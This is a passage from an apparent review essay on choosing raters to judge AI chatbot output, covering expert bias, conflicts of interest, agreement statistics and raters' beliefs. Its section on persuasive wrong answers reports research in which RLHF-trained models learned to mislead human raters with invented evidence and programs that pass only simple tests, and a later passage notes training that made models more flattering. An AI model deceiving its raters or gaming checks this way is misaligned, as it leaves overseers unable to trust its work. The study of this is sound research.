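Li found evidence of both bias and expertise. With the total number of related reviewers held constant, each additional permanent one raised an applicant's chance of a fundable score, which averaged 21.4%, by about 0.7 percentage points for reasons unrelated to quality. Committees were also about twice as sensitive to quality when the related reviewer was permanent. For an applicant with one related reviewer, a rise of one standard deviation in quality, or 51 citations, added 1.6 percentage points to the chance of a fundable score if that reviewer was permanent and 0.7 points if temporary.

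When Li divided the applications into quarters by quality, having a permanent specialist in the room mostly helped the best ones and made no detectable difference in the bottom quarter. The model predicts this pattern if the specialist both favours the applications and is better informed about them. Favouritism helps any application, while better information helps strong ones and hurts weak ones, so the two effects work against each other when an application is weak.

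Li then estimated which grants NIH would have funded if committees had treated applicants related to permanent members like unrelated applicants. About 2,500 applications would have changed status, and the funded research would have earned about 3% fewer citations. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) describes this as the expected drop in quality if closely linked reviewers were excluded. Li concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias, and that wording seems about right for a 3% difference.

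Li's simulation, though, removes the effect of closeness from the committee's decisions but keeps the same members. A real ban would replace the specialist with someone else. More importantly for AI developers, the neutral alternative at NIH is another biomedical scientist, while a developer that turns away pharmacologists may end up with copywriters. The loss of knowledge would then be larger than anything Li measured, though the pharmacologists' bias could also be larger if the manufacturer had paid them.

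### What citations fail to measure

Li's result depends on how well citations measure quality. Citations reflect how much other scientists use a piece of work, but not whether it helped a patient or whether anyone could replicate it. Since Li counted only articles that appeared within about a year of the review, she also missed later discoveries that a perceptive reviewer might have foreseen. She got similar results when she tested wider windows and when she included all later articles that acknowledged a funded grant, but both tests still rely on publications and citations.

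More worryingly, the scientists who cite an article may share the reviewers' bias. If a committee overrated a fashionable topic and the rest of the profession then over-cited it, the committee's favouritism would look like foresight. Li discusses a version of this problem, the Matthew effect, in which established scientists get credit because they are established. She reduces it by comparing applicants cited by the same number of reviewers, who should be about equally well known. But this comparison can't correct for errors shared by a whole field. Gold items for AI raters have the same weakness if specialists from one school of thought write both the items and the accepted answers.

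A 3% gain in citations among people who applied also leaves out two possible effects of reviewer bias. Li told the American Economic Association that an "old boys club" might discourage a student from a minority group or a rural college, who would then never enter the field. In Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, an article from Li's business school, Li says that a researcher who expects reviewers to be against her field may put less work into her research and her application.

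### Specialists can be too generous or too harsh

Li saw only the committees' final scores, because NIH destroys individual reviewers' scores. *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (2024) uses the scores that reviewers gave on their own before meeting. The data cover 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark. Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj used a language model to compare the text of each proposal with the reviewer's own publications, and counted the reviewer as an expert in the closest quarter of pairings. For example, an endocrinologist would count as an expert on treating pre-diabetes in obese patients but not on brain disorders.

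The experts' scores predicted how funded projects turned out. On a five-step scale, an expert score one step worse was associated with 20% fewer publications and 63% fewer citations. The other reviewers were also internationally recognised scholars, but their scores had no significant relationship with any of the outcomes. This looks like the case where a crowd gives every answer a middling score and recruiting more people doesn't help. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence over funding but were no better at predicting results, so a developer shouldn't treat a distinguished CV as a substitute for knowing the topic.

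But the experts were also too generous. Their low scores were generally accurate, but they often gave high scores to projects that later disappointed. The foundation had already reassigned any proposal on which a reviewer had a conflict of interest, so ordinary conflicts don't explain this. Franzoni and colleagues suggest that experts may exaggerate the importance of their field, look for confirmation of what they already believe, or promote their area deliberately. The researchers could observe outcomes only for funded proposals. To correct for this, they assume that a reviewer's workload affects which proposals win but not how the research turns out. This seems plausible, though they can't prove it.

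Other studies find the opposite bias. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment in which reviewers scored research proposals without knowing who had written them, and were harsher on proposals closer to their own expertise. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, found a similar pattern in ordinary reviews, where the applicants' names were visible. Across 1,450 evaluations of 725 biomedical applications, reviewers who rated their own expertise more highly gave worse scores. The seniority of the reviewer and the applicant could alter the pattern, so social networks may have had some influence.

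These findings may be compatible. Li's related reviewers had cited the applicant, so they had probably found her earlier work useful, whereas a reviewer who works on the same topic may think her methods are poor. Specialists may also notice flaws that others miss, so their harsh scores could be more accurate. Experienced reviewers tend to be strict in general. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026) cites earlier research in which people who rated many applications were stricter and more reliable than those who rated few.

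A developer therefore can't assume that specialists will favour their own subject. It also needs to know whether they are harsh towards all answers or only some. A pharmacologist who marks down every answer about blood pressure will still rank two of them correctly. But her scores could seriously distort a comparison between a chatbot's average score in pharmacology and its average in tax law if the tax lawyers are lenient.

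### Financial stakes and rivalry

The specialists in these studies had an intellectual stake in the work. The best evidence on financial stakes comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether a new drug is safe and effective. Many of these experts have consulted for drug companies, owned their shares or taken their research grants.

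*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes that 1,379 committee members cast between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only financial ties were to the drug's sponsor had about 1.5 times the odds of voting in its favour as members with no ties. Members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone had about five times the odds of members with no ties. If a member with no ties had a 50% chance of voting for the drug, members of these two groups would have chances of about 60% and 83%. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors were not detectably more likely to vote in the sponsor's favour than members with no ties.

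Pham-Kanter's study measured favouritism, but it had no independent measure of which drugs deserved approval, so it can't show whether the sponsor's advisers were also better at telling good drugs from bad. The payments may not have caused all of the fivefold difference in odds, since a company is likely to invite advisers who already think well of its drug. Still, that difference is far larger than the favouritism Li found, and advisers would need a great deal of extra knowledge to make up for it.

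Conflicts of interest may affect final decisions less than they affect individual votes. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie, Almeida and colleagues, 2006) found only a weak link between some kinds of conflict and members' votes. Excluding every member with a conflict would not have changed the result of any meeting studied.

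The formula helps explain why a few conflicted members may do little harm. If only a quarter of a pool has a bias of 0.5, the pool's average bias is 0.125, and its square is about 0.016, compared with 0.25 if everyone were biased. A mixed pool can even have a lower error than either group alone. In the earlier example with 12 raters, the biased experts and the neutral laypeople each had an error of 0.33. Six of each would have an error of 0.27, because the laypeople dilute the experts' bias and the experts reduce the noise. This assumes that everyone scores independently. On a real committee, a persuasive member with a stake can also shift her colleagues' votes.

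Experts' stakes also bias the result less when they pull in different directions. If some experts have worked for the manufacturer and others for its rivals, b in the formula is their average bias. The differences between their biases act like noise, and their effect shrinks as the pool grows. Opposing ties may also offset each other within one person, which would explain why FDA members with ties on both sides showed no detectable lean. Another explanation is that the most sought-after experts work for several companies and depend on none of them.

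The case for using raters with a stake is weaker when they compete with the people they judge. *Community review* examined funding rounds at JOGL, an open-science community where 65% of the reviewers had also entered their own projects. These applicants gave competing projects significantly lower scores than other reviewers did. JOGL required applicants in some rounds to review at least three projects, and applicants reported less expertise in what they reviewed than other reviewers did. Their lower expertise might explain a little of why they gave lower scores, but the link between expertise and scores was weak across all reviewers.

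### Which stakes cost more than the knowledge is worth?

A developer deciding whether to accept a rater with a stake should ask whether someone without the stake could supply the same knowledge. People don't learn pharmacology by owning a company's shares, so a developer loses little by turning shareholders away or asking them to sell. Competing with the project under review doesn't give raters expertise either. The same reasoning would apply to an AI company's employee who rates a rival's chatbot, unless the rating requires knowledge that only people in the industry have.

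Paid work for a single company is a harder case, because people learn from it. A pharmacologist who has spent ten years on one manufacturer's drug probably knows things about it that others don't. But there are usually pharmacologists who have worked for several manufacturers, or who treat patients with the drug and take no company's money. The developer should prefer them when they are available. They may know slightly less about the drug, but on Pham-Kanter's evidence an exclusive tie is the kind most likely to sway a judgment.

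Intellectual commitments are different, because they usually can't be separated from the knowledge. Someone who has studied a class of drugs for twenty years will have opinions about it, and so will any equally qualified replacement. NIH's practice reflects this distinction to some extent. It bars an applicant's close colleagues from reviewing the application but lets reviewers judge work in their own field. It also expects reviewers who feel unable to be objective to step aside, whatever the size of the interest, but this depends on them recognising their own bias.

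A developer can recruit committed specialists from different schools of thought instead of excluding them. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* reports a similar proposal to put reviewers from several fields on each panel and add senior scientists with broad interests, to counter specialists who overvalue their own area. For the blood-pressure drug, the developer might include a cardiologist who prefers older, cheaper treatments. With enough test items, the developer could also measure each rater's bias and adjust for it.

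Occasionally nobody outside the company has the knowledge. If the drug is new, the manufacturer's scientists may be the only people who have seen the full trial data. The developer could ask them to report what the data show and provide the evidence, and have independent pharmacologists score the chatbot's answers.

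## Do experts judge AI output more reliably than other raters?

The case for accepting a pharmacologist with a stake in a drug assumed that she judges answers about it better than a layperson does. Grant reviewers do seem to judge proposals better when they know the topic. But many chatbot replies offer comfort or advice, and it isn't obvious that anyone is an expert on those. Several recent studies have compared experts with other raters and found that experts do much better on some tasks than on others. Most of these studies measure agreement between raters, because researchers can calculate it without knowing the right answer.

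### Measuring agreement

Suppose two raters score four chatbot replies from 1 to 5. One gives 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the other gives 2, 2, 4 and 4. They match on only two replies, but they are just a point apart on the others. Weighted kappa gives credit for near misses by penalising each gap according to its size, usually its square. The squared gaps here are 1, 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.5. To estimate what chance would produce, pair every score from the first rater with every score from the second, whichever replies they belong to. The squared gaps in those 16 pairs average 3.5, so

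weighted kappa = 1 − 0.5/3.5 ≈ 0.86

Krippendorff's alpha is also 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of raters and pools all their scores to estimate chance disagreement. Suppose two raters check 100 replies for harm, and each flags five, with only one in common. They agree on 92 replies, yet alpha is only about 0.16, because two raters flagging five replies each at random would agree on about 90. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) found the same pattern in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, when they repeated 14 text-labelling tasks from political science. In four tasks where few texts fitted the category, the coders agreed on over 85% of texts, but alpha was below 0.45.

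The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies. The rest comes from noise and, in the version used below, from some raters being harsher than others. If real differences contribute a variance of 1 and the other sources add 3, the ICC for one rater is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. Averaging the scores of three raters reduces the variance from the other sources from 3 to 1, which raises the ICC to 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. All three statistics tend to be low when the replies are very similar, because raters have little real difference to agree about.

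Raters can agree closely with one another and still be wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked students with programming experience whether AI-written programs were correct. The students' judgments correlated with one another at 0.63 but with actual correctness at only 0.49. If correctness were the only influence they shared, their judgments would correlate with one another at about 0.24 (0.49 squared). Much of the remaining agreement probably came from their shared habit of trying only two or three simple tests per program, which would have led many of them to accept the same faulty programs.

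### Empathy in 200 conversations

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared how experts, crowdworkers and language models rated 200 text conversations in which one person describes a problem and another tries to be supportive. The experts were two senior communications professors and a junior scholar. The four rating schemes, a mix of existing and new, had 21 questions in total, such as how far the supporter dismissed the other person's emotions.

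The experts' median weighted kappa across the questions was 0.58. They agreed most about visible behaviour, with a median of 0.77 on whether the supporter gave practical advice. On whether a reply communicated an understanding of the person's feelings, the median was only 0.29. The median agreement between the crowdworkers' average scores and the experts' scores was 0.33 in the paper's results table, but 0.20 in its discussion section. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.60 with a prompt that included three examples scored by experts.

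Crowdworkers also gave more generous ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions, and averaging ratings from more crowdworkers would not remove this shared bias. In one conversation, the supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts called this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone has. One crowdworker agreed, but others marked the reply as validating emotions, encouraging the person to say more, or demonstrating understanding. In 48% of the conversations that the experts judged dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding.

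No two experts disagreed in that way. The comparison is somewhat unfair because each of these conversations had between two and eleven crowdworkers but only three experts, which gave the crowd more chances to include an odd reading. The experts also co-wrote the paper, and one had trained under another, which may have made their views more alike.

A more serious difficulty is that the people who had described their problems agreed more with the crowd than with the experts. Kumar and colleagues had these recipients' own ratings for six questions about how a reply would make them feel. The median kappa with those ratings was 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts. Kumar and colleagues suggest that recipients and crowdworkers may both inflate their scores out of politeness. That is possible, but a recipient is surely the best authority on whether she felt understood. The experts may have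 judged technique better than they judged its effect on the recipient.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) found much less agreement among experts. They wrote prompts from imaginary users with mental-health problems and collected 360 replies from four AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. Three psychiatrists discussed the rating scales and practised together for 90 minutes, then independently scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

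The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single psychiatrist's scores ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, depending on which quality was rated. Values below 0.40 are considered poor under a common guideline. With all the qualities pooled, the ICC was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in scores reflected differences between replies. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised it to 0.525, which is considered fair under the same guideline.

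The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study agreed slightly less on replies that might reinforce hallucinations than on those involving suicide or self-harm, although the researchers stress that agreement was worst on the latter two. The psychiatrists' scores differed from their average by 0.602 points for hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but only about 0.14 points.

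Interviews after the scoring showed that much of the disagreement came from different clinical philosophies. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed replies that avoided harm. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, so a safe but cold reply could fail. Psychiatrist C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances and gave the lowest scores overall.

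The clearest example is "boundaries", which measured how clear a reply was about an AI's limitations. C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, and explained in the interview that a high score required the chatbot to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. A thought it was enough for the chatbot to suggest professional help and not claim to be providing therapy. A's average score was 3.8 and C's was 2.1. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, meaning that scores for the same reply differed more than scores picked at random from the pool. This can happen when raters have consistently different standards, because two randomly picked scores may both come from the same rater.

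Experts' explanations of their own scores aren't always reliable. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, asked nine experts what criteria they had used to score AI-generated business proposals. When the researchers gave these criteria to a language model that was predicting each expert's scores, its predictions got worse for seven of the nine. The model was small and may have used the criteria badly, but the experts may also have been rationalising their scores afterwards. The psychiatrists could have done the same, although C's explanation fits C's scores very well.

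Jafari and colleagues doubt that further discussion would produce agreement, since someone would have to abandon a defensible philosophy. That seems right when the question is whether a chatbot must say that it is an AI. But the psychiatrists would presumably agree on whether a particular reply said so, so a developer could separate the two questions, as Coyne proposes.

Clearer rules can also help, as they did with hate speech. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one task's instructions, adding fuller definitions and guidance for mixed cases, and agreement among the three coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. The coders were the researchers and had already labelled the same texts, so a new team might improve less.

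### Why did one group of experts agree more?

The choice of statistic explains little of the difference between the two studies. Kumar's experts had a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.55 across questions, while the psychiatrists' pooled alpha was 0.147.

A better explanation is that the experts answered different kinds of question. Kumar's experts mostly judged what a reply did, such as asking a question or giving advice. The psychiatrists also had to judge how likely a reply was to cause harm and how severe the harm might be. Both depend on a user they couldn't see and on events that might take years to unfold. Psychiatrist B remarked that two raters might imagine different patients. The range of material may also have mattered. Kumar and colleagues deliberately included high-scoring and low-scoring conversations from three of their four datasets, whereas the psychiatrists rated replies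 from four modern chatbots. Those replies may have been quite similar, which would lower the ICC.

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, found both high and low expert agreement within a single set of AI replies. They asked GPT-5.6 to respond to Reddit posts from people who were venting or wanted advice. Two clinically trained raters scored 60 of the replies, and 94 members of the public scored those 60 and 30 others. The raters looked for comforting, reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsement (agreeing with the user's account of who or what was to blame).

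| Behaviour in the reply | Agreement between the two experts | Agreement between lay raters | Share of expert-confirmed cases that lay majorities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting | 0.80 | 0.27 | 86% |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.26 | 67% |
| Endorsement | 0.40 | 0.08 | 60% |

The expert figures are weighted kappas and the lay figures are ICCs, which are similar enough for a rough comparison. The experts agreed far more than the lay raters on all three behaviours, but their agreement on endorsement was still weak, and the 60% detection rate rests on only 30 cases that both experts had marked. Some of the lay raters' disagreement was noise, since their average score on endorsement agreed with the experts' average at 0.41, about as well as the two experts agreed with each other.

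### What can three experts show?

A panel of three can reveal serious disagreement among qualified people, but it is too small to show how common each view is. Suppose 20% of psychiatrists share C's standard for boundaries. A random panel of three would include none of them about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and a random panel of ten about 11% of the time. If the three vote on whether a reply is safe, replacing one member can reverse any two-to-one verdict.

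Jafari and colleagues had one psychiatrist for each philosophy, so they couldn't separate the effect of a philosophy from the habits of the person who held it. Each psychiatrist scored each reply only once, so we don't know how consistent their own scores would be if they repeated the task a month later. The pooled ICC has a narrow confidence interval, from 0.245 to 0.293, presumably because there were 360 replies. Another three psychiatrists could still produce a quite different figure, especially if they had trained outside the United States. Jafari and colleagues say that other panels need to repeat the study before anyone draws broader conclusions.

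### Scoring experts against the truth

When answers can be checked, researchers can measure experts' accuracy. In *DeepFact* (2026), researchers with PhD-level expertise verified claims in AI-written reports. Conditions favoured the experts. Each had published on the topic, proposed the questions that the reports answered, and chose the reports they felt most confident about. They also knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests. Yet they labelled only 60.8% of the gold items correctly. Laypeople didn't take the test and might have done much worse, but the result shows that one expert's label isn't a safe gold standard for complicated claims.

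Expertise may matter more for finding errors than for choosing the better answer. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators, classed as beginner, advanced and expert, compared physicians' advice about medication with ChatGPT's. Each preferred the physicians' advice in at least 97% of 70 cases, and their agreement was high (alpha = 0.943). Agreement fell to 0.486 when they looked for factual errors. The expert found errors in 39 of the chatbot's answers, the beginner in 32 and the advanced evaluator in 23. The expert also found errors in 12 of the physicians' answers, while the others each found them in four or five. Because there was only one evaluator at each level, these differences may reflect the individuals rather than their expertise, and the expert might have been too quick to call something an error.

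Time also affects raters' accuracy. In another of Wen and colleagues' experiments, teachers, writers and other experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was correct. Before the model underwent RLHF, these raters were wrong about 42% of the time. The accepted answers came from people who had read the passages without a time limit, so judging these questions correctly evidently depended more on time than on credentials.

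### Persuasive wrong answers

Wen and colleagues then trained the models with RLHF and tested the raters again. The models barely improved at the tasks, but raters approved more of their answers. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41% to 65%. In programming, it rose by 18 percentage points. The models had learned to invent or select supporting evidence, and to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. These models were small by today's standards, but current developers still train on human approval, so training still rewards wrong answers that convince raters.

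Lay raters also tend to accept medical answers, even inaccurate ones. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, showed 96 people answers from doctors and from GPT-3 without saying which was which. Participants called 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, compared with 87% of the inaccurate AI answers and 81% of the doctors' answers. So they had some ability to tell accurate AI answers from inaccurate ones, but they still accepted most of the inaccurate ones. An answer counted as inaccurate if physicians had mostly doubted or rejected it, so some were doubtful rather than plainly wrong. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) reports a similar result for newer chatbots, with ten laypeople rating all the models favourably and with little difference between them. In one case the answers that physicians considered more accurate were harder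 for laypeople to understand.

In Chi and colleagues' study, the AI endorsed users' accounts more often when told to act as a friend than when told to act as a therapist, but lay raters found the two styles about equally helpful. A developer could not tell from this group's preference ratings that its chatbot had started taking the user's side. Endorsement isn't always wrong, since a user may have been treated badly.

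Experts can be misled too, sometimes by citations that seem to support a wrong answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with AI advice, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the AI was wrong, physicians resisted its advice 92% of the time if its citation didn't support the answer, but only 35% of the time if the citation seemed to support it. The questions with seemingly supportive citations may have been harder in other ways, but even specialists clearly don't check citations automatically. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), only one of ten experts judging AI answers about academic papers set out to check whether the references were correct.

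Knowing who wrote an answer can also affect experts' ratings. In Shekar and colleagues' study, physicians who knew the source rated AI answers significantly lower than doctors' answers, while a separate group who didn't know the source rated the two about equally. Developers should therefore hide the source from raters wherever they can.

### Where expertise pays

Lay raters may be good enough to judge how a reply comes across. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* repeated an earlier comparison of chatbot and physician replies on an online forum, but with a large sample of ordinary online participants. Like the expert evaluators in the original study, they rated the chatbot's replies as better and more empathic. A developer who wanted only that overall result would have gained little by paying for clinicians.

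Expertise helps more when output can be checked against a correct answer and non-experts would miss the mistake. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes AI systems citing non-existent statutes in a Polish legal exam. A lawyer might recognise such a citation as false or know where to look it up, but a layperson would see what looked like careful research. The researchers warn that such texts could give non-experts false confidence, though they didn't test this on laypeople in this part of their work.

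Omissions are even harder for non-experts to notice. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used criteria written by physicians to score the medical summaries that Google's AI places above search results. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points the summaries lost. A patient reading a fluent summary can't tell that it left out a dangerous interaction.

The same evaluation shows how much clear criteria can help. The summaries passed a general check for false information 93.4% of the time. For 2,065 questions, physicians had also named a specific wrong or harmful claim to look for, such as advice to test a patient's blood every two weeks when the drug could become toxic within days. The summaries made at least one such claim in 22.2% of those cases. Once a physician has named the error, a rater with much less training can probably spot it. A developer with a small budget for experts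 might therefore get more from having them write such criteria than score every answer, provided several experts review the criteria for mistakes and bias.

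## Do raters' convictions and interests change how they judge AI output?

How much raters' convictions and interests change their labels depends heavily on the material. Raters' attitudes to race strongly predict whether they call an anti-Black remark racist, but their age and sex have little to do with the advice they would give a friend. There is hardly any direct evidence on whether having a financial stake in AI changes raters' labels.

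### Attitudes to race and ratings of toxicity

The classic measurements used social media posts rather than chatbot output. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans on Mechanical Turk how offensive and how racist they found 15 short posts. Five of the posts were anti-Black, such as a question about why there is no white history month. Participants then answered questions about their politics and attitudes, including racist beliefs and support for offensive speech.

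Participants who scored higher for racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, which means that racist beliefs accounted for about a third of the variation in ratings (the correlation squared). Political conservatism had a correlation of −0.44 and accounted for about a fifth. Sex accounted for only about 3%, with women rating the posts as slightly more racist than men did. Black participants found the posts a little more offensive than white participants did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), but the two groups' racism ratings did not differ significantly. Fleisig and colleagues describe hate-speech research in which attitudes also predicted ratings better than demographics did.

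Conservative raters were more lenient than liberals on some posts but more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic, so the same political leaning produced errors in opposite directions.

The correlation of −0.57 probably overstates how much raters' beliefs affect their judgments. The questionnaire partly measured whether people deny that racial inequality exists, and one of the posts said that anti-Black racism isn't a big deal. People who agree with that post are unlikely to call it racist, so the questionnaire and the ratings partly measured the same thing. Participants also filled in the questionnaires after rating the posts, and may have tried to make their answers consistent with their ratings.

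In a second study, closer to ordinary labelling work, Sap and colleagues had 173 raters label 571 posts, with six raters per post. The coefficient linking racist beliefs to racism ratings was only −0.19, and political leaning no longer had a significant effect on ratings of anti-Black posts. The two studies used different statistics, and the second measured each attitude with a single question, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, attitudes seem to matter less across a large, mixed set of posts than across five posts researchers picked for the purpose.

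### Group differences in ratings of chatbots

*DICES Dataset* (2023) introduced a set of chatbot conversations, each with safety ratings from many people and those people's demographic details. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) compared 350 of these conversations, each rated by 123 people, with four other datasets. The DICES raters disagreed a great deal (alpha = 0.24), but their demographics predicted their ratings only weakly. Demographics better predicted ratings of politeness, offensiveness, toxicity and doctors' communication with patients.

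Xu and colleagues suggest that judgments of harm are too complex to follow demographic lines. Another possible explanation is that raters understood the task differently. Oesterling and colleagues, who appear to have studied the same 350 conversations, found that some raters marked the chatbot down for things the user had said.

Group differences were clearer when the material was more provocative. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, put gender-related prompts to a model without safety filtering, then had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five of its replies. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. Toxicity ratings did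 not differ significantly by politics or ethnicity.

Those percentages are regression estimates of changes in odds, so reading them as differences in average scores makes the gaps seem larger than they are. If half of women would call a reply toxic, odds that are 18% lower mean that about 45% of men would. Members of the same group also disagreed a lot. Alpha for toxicity was 0.38 among women, 0.38 among men and 0.33 among conservatives, so it is hard to predict from a rater's group how she will label a particular reply.

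A study of everyday dilemmas found even smaller differences. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, recruited 550 raters and had ten of them choose the better of two actions in each of 2,262 situations. In one, a flash sale on a trip to Iceland is about to end, and the buyer hasn't checked her savings or her work schedule. All ten raters said she should wait. The researchers counted how often each group chose the action that showed empathy, assertiveness, impulsiveness or control of emotions. Empathetic choices made up 42% of the total for both British and American raters, 41% for women and 43% for men. The largest gap between age groups on any trait was six percentage points.

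This is good evidence against large demographic effects on ordinary advice, but nearly all the raters were British or American, and the published comparison doesn't cover political or moral attitudes. The averages could also hide differences, because two groups can choose the empathetic action equally often but in different situations.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) introduced the dataset from which Sana and colleagues drew their 145 raters. It covers 1,500 people and deliberately includes controversial and value-laden topics. The dataset offers another way to see how much people's preferences differ. If they differed greatly, a model trained to suit one person should please that person much more than a model trained on everyone's ratings.

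In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this by bringing back 530 of the participants two years later. Each talked to four models without knowing which was which. People preferred the two models trained on PRISM ratings to an ordinary model and to one that had only a written profile of the user. But the model trained on a person's own ratings did only slightly better than the one trained on the pooled ratings. Adding a summary of the person's preferences to a profile of their demographics made little difference.

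People's tastes may therefore be fairly similar even on contested topics. Or the 45 or so ratings that the average participant gave may have been too few for the training method to capture much about anyone's tastes. Kirk and colleagues also found that training on the ratings made models wordier, more flattering and more likely to try to build a relationship with the user. If raters in every group reward flattery, balancing the pool by politics or ethnicity won't remove that bias.

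### Judges with opposed beliefs about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose judges for their beliefs about COVID-19, selecting 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates. The judges decided whether claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block airborne germs less well than surgical masks. Experts had already checked the claims against journal articles.

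Each judge gave a first answer, heard arguments from OpenAI's GPT-4o in one of two formats, and then answered again. In a debate, two AI advisers argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question them. In the other format, a single adviser argued for a randomly assigned side, so it defended a falsehood about half the time.

| Format | Judges' beliefs | Correct before | Correct after |
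|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Debate | Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Single adviser | Mainstream | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Single adviser | Sceptical | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Both groups improved by about seven points after debate, so the gap between them stayed at about two points. Rahman and colleagues report that debate helped mainstream judges by 15.2 points and sceptics by 4.7, but these figures compare debate with the single adviser. Most of the difference between the two gains arises because the single adviser made mainstream judges worse. The researchers suggest that debate may equalize performance between belief groups, but their test of this was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

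It is more surprising that the gap was so small to begin with. Raters probably can't judge such specific claims from their general beliefs about the pandemic. For instance, someone who trusts masks might wrongly reject the claim about cloth ones. On this material, a developer that turned away every sceptic would have gained only a few points of accuracy.

The sceptics were also harder to mislead. When judges started with the right answer and the single adviser argued for the wrong one, sceptics kept the right answer 61% of the time, compared with 39% for mainstream judges. Sceptics still responded to good advice. When they were wrong and the adviser was right, they changed their minds 72% of the time, almost as often as mainstream judges (78%). Each of these figures is based on 40 to 76 sessions, so they are rough. But a developer testing whether its chatbot can talk people out of correct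 answers should be careful about recruiting only people with conventional views.

The conference abstract of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* also covers human judges of climate change claims. Across both topics, debate beat the single adviser by 4–10%. The abstract doesn't break down the climate result by belief, so it doesn't show whether debate narrowed any gap between judges with different beliefs.

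### Work labelled as AI-made or human-made

Writers, artists and some clinicians compete with AI for work, which gives them a reason to judge its output harshly. The cleanest way to test for such a bias is to show people the same work and change only the label. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews many experiments that do this. People liked the same paintings less, and found them less beautiful and profound, when the paintings were labeled as machine-made. An AI label also lowered ratings of music and made news headlines seem less credible. For visual art, the label reduced perceived creativity and awe more among people who believe that only humans can be creative.

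In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals (2025) showed 556 participants passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions by GPT-4. Some saw the correct author labels, some saw them swapped and some saw none. Labelling a passage as human-written made people 13.7 percentage points more likely to favour it. AI judges had the same bias, but it was stronger, at 34.3 points. Haverals suggests that the models learned it from human culture, including the preference data used in their training. A developer that replaces human raters with AI judges should therefore still hide the source of each passage.

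Todasco (2026), in *Know Your Author*, had 254 people read one of two very short stories and found no average penalty for an AI label, even though readers assumed that stories labelled as human-written had taken far longer to write. People who were more positive about AI were more willing to recommend a story labelled as AI-written, but their attitude made no difference for stories labelled as human-written. A pool split between AI enthusiasts and opponents could therefore show no average bias even if many of its raters were biased.

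Studies of clinicians are smaller and harder to interpret. Shekar and colleagues found that physicians marked AI answers down only when they knew the source. But just six physicians rated the answers blind, so the difference may be partly due to which physicians were in each group.

In *Evaluation of GPT-4 for chest X-ray impression generation* (2023), four radiologists scored written summaries of X-rays and guessed whether a human or an AI had written each one. Summaries they thought were human-written averaged 18.1, while those they attributed to AI averaged 13.4. The radiologists often cited factual errors as their reason for suspecting an AI, so poor quality probably led to both the suspicion and the low scores, though prejudice against AI could also explain the gap.

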